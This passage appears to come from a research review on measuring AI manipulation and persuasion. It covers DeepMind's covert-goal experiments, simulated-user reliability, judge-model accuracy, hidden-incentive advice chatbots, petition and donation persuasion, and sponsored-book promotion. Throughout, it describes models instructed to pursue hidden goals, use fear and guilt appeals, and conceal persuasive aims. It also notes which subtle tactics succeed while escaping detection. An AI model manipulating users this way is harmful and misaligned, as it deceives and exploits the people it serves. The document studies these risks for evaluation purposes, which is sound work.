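The closest evidence on propensity comes from the DeepMind study, whose researchers also ran the public-policy experiment with simulated participants. They gave the simulator one of four personas, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance to the assistant's suggestions. The same kind of judge model counted replies that contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues. In the simulated control condition, the model had no covert goal and just helped the user decide. The human control group read cards, so it has no equivalent figure.

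| Instructions to the model | Replies with a cue, simulated users | Replies with a cue, real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Covert goal and manipulative tactics | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Covert goal only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the user decide | 1.9% | – |

The rate was more than twice as high with simulated users as with real people under both kinds of steering. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. This is plausible, since some simulated users were instructed to challenge the assistant's advice, and a model with a covert goal may resort to pressure when its first argument fails. However, the researchers also note that they could prompt the target model more adversarially than was acceptable with people, because nobody was exposed to the output. If they did so in these runs, some of the difference comes from the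 target model's instructions rather than from the simulated users.

The simulated dialogues did reproduce the broad pattern. Adding tactics to the instructions multiplied the rate of cues by 2.9 with simulated users and by 3.4 with people. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning outsiders were the most common cues in both settings. A developer relying on simulation would have correctly concluded that the tactics made the model more manipulative, but would have badly misjudged how often the cues appeared with real people.

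In the customer-service studies, cooperative simulators tended to make the agent look better than it was with people, but here the simulated conversations made the target model look worse. Because the direction of the error varies, evaluators cannot correct for simulation by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### Belief change

Simulating a person's reaction is harder, and simulators do it poorly. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They asked eight language models to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed the poster's mind.

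The best of the eight models, GPT-5.5, matched the posters' verdicts 58.9% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 53.9%. A coin toss would match them half the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models made similar numbers of errors but different kinds, as the table shows for three of them. Its figures are percentages of all the replies that a model judged.

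| Who judged the replies | Rejected, but persuaded the poster | Accepted, but did not persuade the poster | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posters themselves | – | – | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |

An evaluator who used GLM-4.7 to play the poster would conclude that a third of the replies were persuasive, while one who used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would conclude that four-fifths were. MiniMax-M2.5 got the total number of persuasive replies almost exactly right but misjudged 43.5% of the individual replies. A simulator can therefore match the average amount of persuasion in a human study and still be nearly useless for identifying which messages persuade people.

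Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a poster's reaction depends on things that the post does not mention. A stranger reading the same exchange might not predict it well either. But the models' errors were also systematic. Their judgments matched one another considerably more than they matched the posters', and they depended on different features of the replies. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Compared with people, the models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Underweighting emotional appeals is a serious weakness in a test of manipulation, where fear and guilt are among the main tactics.

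*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's beliefs change during live conversations. Participants debated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which took the opposite side, and rated their agreement with the claim after each of its messages. About half barely changed their views. The others changed theirs substantially early on, then gradually went partway back. Another language model read conversations with real and simulated users, along with the users' agreement ratings, and scored how human each user seemed. Real users scored 80.0 out of 100, and an ordinary simulated user scored 64.7.

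The researchers also built a simulator that stores a few of the simulated person's beliefs as linked probabilities outside the language model. For example, raising the probability that short videos reduce attention span also raises the probability that social media make people stupid. Each time the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate claims. A formula then adjusts the probabilities, giving more weight to the style of argument that the simulated person is susceptible to, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. This simulator scored 81.3.

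The improvement suggests that part of the problem comes from asking a language model to improvise a change of mind. But a score slightly above that of real people shows only that the judge model could not tell simulated users from real ones. A simulated saver's views could shift as a real person's might, a little early on and then partly back, and the simulated saver could still choose the bond when a real saver with the same views would not.

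*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered randomised study with members of the public, found that simulated patients were a poor guide to how real participants fared. This is again a test of assistance, but it concerns what people conclude from a conversation as well as how they talk. A good answer helps only if the patient has mentioned the right symptoms and understands which part of the reply to act on. Both may be easy for a simulator whose prompt contains a tidy description of the symptoms.

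### Results depend on the model playing the user

Simulators also differ in their faults, so a difference in scores between two tests may come from the simulators rather than the agents. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

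The effect was larger in the study by Yan and colleagues, whose topic is closer to influence. They measured how often simulated users treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by confiding in it or asking what it thought. The share of such messages ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on which model played the user, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% depending on which model played the assistant. Message length may explain part of the difference between user models, because the models that wrote longer messages also had higher rates.

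Conclusions about vulnerable users also depended on which model played the user. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised the rate by 24.0 percentage points with Claude Haiku 5.5, which a researcher would report as a major risk factor, but by only 1.6 points with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Simulated users may also be insensitive to what an evaluator wants to test. When Yan and colleagues told the assistant to be sycophantic, its behaviour changed a great deal, but simulated users' tendency to treat it as having a mind rose by only 1.0 point. They warn against reading this small effect as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe, citing a parallel study of simulated and real users by Cohen and colleagues (2026), in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real users.

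Running a test with several simulators is sensible because it shows how much the result depends on which one is used. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it looks. Mehri and colleagues found that most of their 24 simulators behaved similarly to one another and differently from real users, so several could agree and all be wrong. A mixture of two simulators with complementary behaviour was closer to real users than either was alone.

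### Whether simulators can still rank models

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant may not need realistic rates, only to know which version is more manipulative. A simulator that doubled every rate would still rank them correctly. In the DeepMind results, the two kinds of steering ranked the same with simulated users as with people. This is weak evidence that simulators rank models reliably, because a random ordering of two conditions has a 50% chance of being right, and almost any test should find more manipulation from a model instructed to manipulate.

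The reply also assumes that the simulator distorts every model's result in a similar way. That assumption fails if the models react differently to the behaviour the simulator gets wrong. Suppose assistant A misleads 5% of customers who accept its first suggestion and 40% of those who object, while assistant B misleads 15% of both groups. If half of real customers object, A misleads 22.5% of all customers and B misleads 15%. If only a tenth of simulated customers object, A's rate falls to 8.5% while B's stays at 15%, so A wrongly appears safer in the test.

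Some evidence suggests that rankings do change. Moore and colleagues report that leading models ranked differently as persuaders depending on the simulated user. When two simulators produce different rankings, at most one can match the ranking with people. The tau-bench comparisons cannot show whether rankings change, because both teams kept the agent fixed while varying the users.

A model may also do better or worse when the simulated user is a copy of itself. In ImpactBench, Claude Sonnet 5 played every user and was also one of the ten target models. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by never having the same model play both sides of a conversation.

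To show that a simulator ranks models correctly, researchers would need to test the same models, with the same scenarios and instructions, on both simulated users and randomly assigned people, then compare the two rankings. More models make a match stronger evidence, because two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six, but two rankings of five would do so only one time in 120. The test should include models and scenarios that the researchers did not use when building the simulator. It should also measure the outcome of interest, since a simulator could rank models correctly by how often they use guilt but incorrectly by how many people they persuade.

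The ranking of assistants in tests with real people also has to be reliable, which takes a large study. If one assistant persuades 50% of savers to choose the bond and another persuades 60%, a study needs about 385 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 50% and 52%, it needs about 9,800 per assistant. Researchers could therefore check whether a simulator distinguishes clearly different assistants, but rarely whether it ranks similar ones correctly.

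Even a simulator that passed this test would need checking again if developers used it to train their models. A model rewarded for doing well with simulated users may learn to exploit their quirks, and its rank would reflect how well it handles the simulator. A correct ranking would also be of limited use to a bank deciding whether to approve a single assistant. The bank needs to know how many customers the assistant will mislead, because even the least manipulative of ten models might mislead too many.

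## Measuring model behaviour, beliefs and actions

Even when the savings test uses real people, the researchers must decide what to measure. They could have a judge model count the manipulative replies, or ask participants how good a choice they think the bond is. They could also offer participants a call with an adviser about opening the bond and see who accepts, or give them real money and see where they put it. Each measure is closer than the last to what worries the bank, but each predicts the next only under certain assumptions.

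| Outcome | In the savings test | What must hold to reach the next outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled behaviour | A judge finds an invented deadline in a reply | The saver reads the deadline, believes it and gives it weight |
| Stated belief | Her rating of the bond rises from 40 to 65 out of 100 | The rating is sincere and strong enough to make her want to do something |
| Commitment in principle | She asks for a call about opening the bond | She would still say yes if it cost her something |
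| Costly action | She puts her own money into the bond | The bond leaves her worse off (the step from action to harm) |

Any of these assumptions can fail. The saver may skim past the deadline. She may raise her rating because she senses the researchers want her to, or agree to a call because refusing feels rude. Even the costly action may not harm her, because the bond may suit her. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues use small apparent losses as a stand-in.

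The table orders outcomes by how close they are to harm, but people need not pass through them in that order. A saver who already preferred the bond might open it today because the assistant offered to fill in the form, without changing her opinion of it.

### Manipulative replies and changed minds

The DeepMind policy experiments recorded all four kinds of outcome, so they show whether a model that manipulates more also persuades more. The outcome percentages below come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues publish.

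| | Information cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Willing to donate from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Adding tactics to the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two chat groups. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. This is inconvenient for developers, because if cues predicted outcomes well, they could count cues before release and skip much of the expensive testing on people.

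The tactics may still have had a modest benefit, since the difference in petition signing was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.4 to 5.5. The two groups also overlapped in what they experienced. If cues occurred independently in each reply, 84% of people in the tactics group and 37% in the other group would have met at least one in a five-reply conversation. Real cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

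The result also does not extend to the other subjects. The tactics made a significant difference to three outcomes in finance and health, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their judge only there.

Akbulut and colleagues also examined how the model's cues correlated with outcomes. Participants were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32 pairs, of which one or two would look significant by chance, though the researchers tested fewer because they left out the rarer cues. They also revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering.

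Even a reliable correlation would not show the cues' effect, because nobody randomly assigned them. Suppose the bank's assistant tries to frighten only customers who have already turned the bond down twice. Appeals to fear would then be correlated with fewer sales, even if they persuaded some customers who would otherwise have refused again. Measuring the effect would require a trial that randomly assigns some people to a model that appeals to fear and others to one that doesn't.

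#### What the action measures counted

In the policy experiments, the behavioural measure was a petition that matched each participant's final opinion, and a signature counted only if the petition took the side the model promoted. Changing someone's opinion to that side therefore made them eligible to count as a signatory. If nobody who started on that side left it, about 69% of card readers and 77% of the tactics group ended up there. Even if both groups had been equally willing to sign, the tactics group would have had about four percentage points more signatories. The actual difference was 6.7 points, so more than half of it may reflect the change in beliefs already measured.

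In finance, participants could stake a bonus on the investment split they had chosen, whether or not it followed the model's advice. The stake could double or fall by half, so betting was reasonable for anyone who trusted their own plan. The measure therefore captures confidence in a decision more directly than it captures whether people followed the model. A conversation that helped people think could also make them more willing to bet.

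### How well the judge recognises manipulation

The 30.3% and 8.8% figures depend on the judge model, which Akbulut and colleagues checked in three ways. They first tested it on clear examples with and without each cue, labelled by two to five outside experts. The judge was right in 94.8% of these cases. Its precision (the share of flagged replies that really contained the cue) was 92.8%, and its recall (the share of real cues it found) was 93.8%.

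The team then assembled a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, taking up to 100 per cue. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions. The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% on this set, and its precision to 69.9%. The replies were mostly borderline by design, so the judge probably did better on ordinary conversations. In simulated dialogues where the model was only helping the user decide, it flagged just 1.9% of replies, which suggests that it rarely flags harmless text as manipulative.

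But a model with something to promote produces more borderline text than one without. If precision in the tactics group were as low as in the harder set, replies correctly flagged as containing cues would make up about 21% of all replies, and any the judge missed would add to that figure. The harder set provides little information about those misses, because an earlier judge chose its examples and any form of manipulation that judge never flagged was excluded.

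Finally, experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, slightly above chance, and their agreement with the lay labellers was −0.046, slightly below it. Akbulut and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the judge has a more stable, if conservative, notion of the cues than lay people do. An alpha of 0.15 is weak support for that, since neither the judge nor the lay labellers came close to matching the experts' labels on these cases.

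Labelling errors tend to hide relationships, so they may explain some of the weak and mixed correlations between cues and outcomes. They can't explain why the two chat groups had such similar outcomes, because that comparison doesn't depend on the judge's labels. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random and compared what people in each group did.

### Attitudes and petition signatures

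Researchers have measured what people think after talking to an AI much more often than what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults from an online panel. Some took part twice, so there were 17,950 responses (8,000 in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026).

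Each participant was randomly assigned to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, the treatment of pigs and child poverty. Most then talked to a leading model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group, about a fifth of the sample, chatted with a model about something neutral, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive campaign updates and click the button. This is a real action that takes a little effort and requires sharing personal details, whereas the DeepMind participants only said whether they would sign an invented petition.

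The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation behind the petition an extra 8p from their bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to let it keep money they had raised when offered another charity. The effect on a tedious clicking task that earned money for the cause was smaller, and was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

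The conversations also raised support for the petition, by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of prompt) and eight in the second, each using a different persuasion strategy. Surprisingly, versions that changed attitudes more did not produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

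Information seems to explain part of the mismatch between attitudes and signing. In the first experiment, telling the model to use facts about the issue in its arguments raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but the two increased signing by similar amounts (12 and 13 points). In the second, the factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. Conditions in which people reported learning more tended to have larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

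The factual strategy still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act and 23.7 for letting the model combine all the strategies. Extra information had no detectable further effect on signing, although it did on attitudes.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds is different from getting them to act. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Similarly, customers who already like the bond might rate it no higher after talking to the bank's assistant but open it that evening, and a test that measured only ratings would miss this effect.

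The missing correlation is based on only 15 data points in one experiment and eight in the other. If the data points are independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Sampling error in each data point also pulls the correlation towards zero. The strategies differed little in the signatures they produced. Their effects spanned 7.5 points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could produce a spread of roughly four points. The results on information are more convincing because they recurred in the second experiment, for which the researchers had registered the analysis in advance.

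The effects on signing are much better established, within limits that Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were paid to have the conversation, and most people would not give a campaigning chatbot seven minutes. Signing a petition is also a smaller commitment than getting vaccinated or moving one's savings. The models only argued for signing, so the experiments don't show whether they could persuade a willing supporter not to sign.

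### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot giving personal advice has a hidden incentive. Its framework, PUPPET, classifies emotional manipulation by how hidden it is, which weaknesses it exploits, how closely it targets the individual, and whether its purpose is good or bad for the user.

In the accompanying experiment, 1,035 people from the US and UK chose a question they might plausibly ask about work or study, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, had five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, and rated it again. For two-thirds of them, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial. With the harmful commercial incentive, for example, the model steered people towards spending and sponsored products, while with the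 prosocial one it pointed out cheaper alternatives. Other incentives concerned emotional dependence, overwork, collecting personal data and promoting a worldview. Half of the conversations also drew on a profile of the participant, including their personality and values.

The table gives the average change in belief, in points. Where the model had an incentive, a positive number means a change in its favour.

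| Incentive | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Harmful incentives moved beliefs by about ten points and prosocial ones hardly at all. Personalisation made no significant difference. Shen and colleagues infer that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but they also suggest that prosocial incentives may have had little effect because people often agree with prosocial advice already. That leaves less room for change, as with honest persuasion in the online quiz. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the incentive's morality from that of the room for change, though choosing statements on which people start near the middle would help.

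One of the main comparisons in the paper's first version is also hard to reconcile with the table. Shen and colleagues report an average shift of 5.8 points across the four groups with an incentive, against 1.4 for the two without, a small but statistically significant effect (0.20 standard deviations). But the four groups were of similar size, and their results average about 4.2. The average is 5.8 only if the signs of the two prosocial results are reversed. With 4.2, the gap would shrink to 2.8 points and its statistical significance would be borderline. The finding for harmful incentives does not depend on this calculation, since those groups moved about 8.6 points more than the groups without an incentive.

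#### Predicting the change from the conversation

Evaluators could estimate efficacy from transcripts if a language model could tell from a conversation how far the person's belief had moved. Shen and colleagues gave four models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

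The individual predictions were poor, even though the correlations sound respectable. Guessing the average belief change for everybody would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a typical error of 20 points on the same kind of measure, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 21.9. Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating alone, because a person who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise. Comparing these predictions with ones made without the conversation would show how much the text adds.

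According to the abstract, the models systematically underestimate belief change, but the results are more mixed. The actual average change was 3.3 points. GPT-4o (2.0) and DeepSeek V3.1 (3.2) predicted less than that, while Gemini 2.0 Flash (5.5) and Llama (6.1) predicted more. As with the simulated forum posters, an evaluator could make a conversation look more or less persuasive by changing the model used to predict belief change.

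PUPPET measured participants' beliefs but not their actions. Participants rated statements after a single session on topics chosen to avoid serious harm, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone bought the sponsored product or handed over the data.

### Classifying manipulation by effect

Derick Jones's white paper *Effect-Based Manipulation* (2026) takes a more radical approach. It uses scenarios to classify influence in a conversation by observable behaviour, how often that behaviour recurs, and its apparent impact on autonomy, decision-making and creative agency. It leaves out the model's motives and internal state, as well as measurements on people.

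The main reason for ignoring intent is that nobody can observe a language model's motives, and an invented deadline costs the saver the same £280 whether or not the assistant "meant" it. This is a good reason not to require intent, but a weaker one for ignoring it. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never treated intent as a simple report on someone's inner state. Courts routinely infer it from conduct or impute it. Testers often have better evidence than a court would, because they wrote the system prompt. If the assistant conceals the early-closure charge only when told to favour the bond, its purpose is fairly clear.

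The more serious objection to the word "effect" is that a transcript records what the assistant wrote but doesn't measure how this affected a person. If the saver types "you've convinced me", that is some evidence of a change, but she may only be ending the chat politely, and if a language model played the saver, there was no person to affect.

A companion paper by Jones examines one exchange in which a chatbot answered a compliment by bringing up authority, control and decision-making, none of which the user had mentioned. The paper claims to document the effect on the user's perception, but the exchange can show only that the chatbot introduced these ideas. Finding out whether they changed her perception would require asking her and comparing her answers with those of people who received a plain "thank you".

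Identifying guilt trips and false urgency in the text is enough only if these labels predict the effect on people. Decades of psychology on such tactics could be cited as evidence that they do, and under the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, an output only has to be likely to have the effect. But attempts to show this link have been discouraging so far. In the DeepMind conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Shen and colleagues tried several existing methods of detecting manipulation on their own conversations and found that none correlated well with how much people's beliefs changed.

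Measuring the effect properly would still not identify manipulation, because honest arguments change minds too. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* holds that manipulators use whatever means will work, and differ from other persuaders in not choosing those means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the instruction to provide facts and evidence was among the most effective at changing attitudes, so classifying instructions by their effect on attitudes would put it among the most manipulative.

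There is no agreed definition of manipulation by AI systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reviews four possible ingredients of one (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and finds problems with measuring each. Testers who have only transcripts can still report the behaviour itself, for example that the assistant invented a deadline in 10% of replies. Whether this is true does not depend on the model's motives or on whether anyone believed the deadline.

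Whether such a report is enough depends on the rule being applied. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Applying that rule to the bank's assistant would require evidence about what happens to the bank's customers, as well as a count of the deadlines the assistant invented.

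## From recruited participants to people outside the study

Suppose the bank runs a proper trial of its assistant with a thousand paid members of an online panel, and 60% choose the bond after talking to the assistant, compared with 50% of those who read a leaflet. The bank still doesn't know how many of its customers will move their savings, because the panel members were paid to talk to the assistant. Customers won't be, and many will never open the chat window.

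### What a paid experiment supplies

Many studies of AI persuasion recruit from websites where people do short tasks for money, and the payment ensures that participants give the conversation at least some attention. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news report on two papers about political persuasion, says the researchers recruited thousands of participants on such platforms. Researchers also choose the subject, so a person who has never thought about farm subsidies may spend ten minutes discussing them. They set a minimum length for the conversation, which was five exchanges in the DeepMind experiments. They also limit what participants learn from other sources. In the e-book experiments, Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books on the web, and people in persuasion studies seldom hear from the other side before they give their final answer.

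These conditions probably make most, but not all, effects larger than they would be outside the study. A saver with £8,000 at stake may read the assistant's replies more carefully than a panel member reads about two invented funds. She is also more likely to care about the answer because the question is her own.

### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from an experiment that supplied all of these conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was an AI model or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which.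 A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

The researchers tried hard to make the human competition strong. Every group except the randomly chosen laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. One group was the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was elite debaters, including four world champions, who picked the policies themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows each group's effect on attitudes compared with the control group, and how far ahead the AI models were.

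| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved attitudes by about 13 points. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Coaching did not change this. The returning debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive than before.

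The models lost their lead only when the researchers limited them to the debaters' length and speed. They normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the models did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims closely predicted the change in attitudes, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

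This explanation makes the result harder to apply to people outside the study, because a long reply can persuade only people who read it. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid. If users skim the first two sentences of each reply, the AI might lose much of its advantage.

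In the fourth study, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, or to a model about a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. The difference of 14.7p is well established (the interval runs from 11.3p to 18.1p). The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less precise, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The donations were real, but they came out of a bonus from the researchers, and people may be more generous with a windfall than with their wages. The canvassers also had to type, and might do better in person.

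Only 3.5% to 5.0% of participants matched with a partner dropped out before giving a final answer. In the first two studies, people dropped out more often when the partner was human, which could have biased the comparison between AI and human persuaders. The AI's lead remained even when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about who had left, so the comparison is trustworthy for these participants. But they had all volunteered, many for several sessions, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

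### Receiving a message before accepting it

Outside a study, almost no one starts the conversation. Political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, and they tried to measure both.

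Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people measured acceptance. In the first, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or a video about something else. The second experiment used a newer model, added transgender rights and the minimum wage as topics, and replaced the teacher's video with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot and the persuasive videos were about equally effective in both experiments. In the first, the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for the lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, and by about 5 points five weeks later.

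To measure reception, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second advertisement, which offered $1 for taking part, reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 wrote at least once and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least twice. In the expert-persuader study, by contrast, at least 95% of the matched participants stayed long enough to give a final answer.

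Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
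| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the effects the researchers assumed. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. They state both assumptions and call the first conservative. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter (0.05 ÷ 0.007), far less than the chatbot even if conversations kept their full effect outside the survey. If conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $340 per persuaded voter.

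A smaller discount is probably right for conversations, since someone typing a reply is paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But assuming that 100% of the effect carries over is too generous, because when the researchers compared transcripts, they found participants from Prolific more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta.

The figures on reception are more solid than the comparison of costs, and they support the paper's main conclusion that chatbots in 2025 did not pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than ordinary campaigning, largely because campaigns could get so few people to talk to them. A campaign that reached all of Prolific's active users in the United States, about 110,000 people, would gain an estimated 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots of their own accord.

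#### From a study effect to a population effect

A single multiplication combines the two steps. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves the participants in a study by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Outside the study, 2% of the population choose to talk to it, and half of the effect lasts until polling day. The average change across the population is then

10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1 points.

The calculation assumes that the 2% who choose to talk to the chatbot respond as the participants did, although they may already agree with the campaign or have come to argue with it. It also assumes that no rival chatbot shifts their views back. The assumption that half the effect lasts may be too high, because only about a seventh of AI's effect remained when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later.

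Some people can change noticeably even when the average change is small. In a country of 50 million adults, the 2% who talk to the chatbot are a million people, and they move by 5 points on average. The share who talk also depends heavily on the product. A campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot, but if 40% of people already consult an assistant on the subject, the same calculation gives an average change of 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 points across the population.

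### When people come for advice

The bank's assistant is in the second position. Customers open it because they want help, so the bank doesn't have to pay for their attention, and they have little reason to expect a sales pitch. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her workplace's AI platform about her burnout, her bad sleep and the cost of her divorce. The hospital then offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the same chatbot whether to take them. An experiment in which a stranger's chatbot argues about zoning laws could easily understate how much influence assistants like these could have.

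The e-book experiments come closest to this situation. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book using either a search engine or one of five leading AI models. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed nothing. The table shows the average score.

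| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the model to promote the sponsored books. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive model without labels reported noticing any bias. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. These tactics are hard to notice in a single conversation because the reader has no neutral description for comparison.

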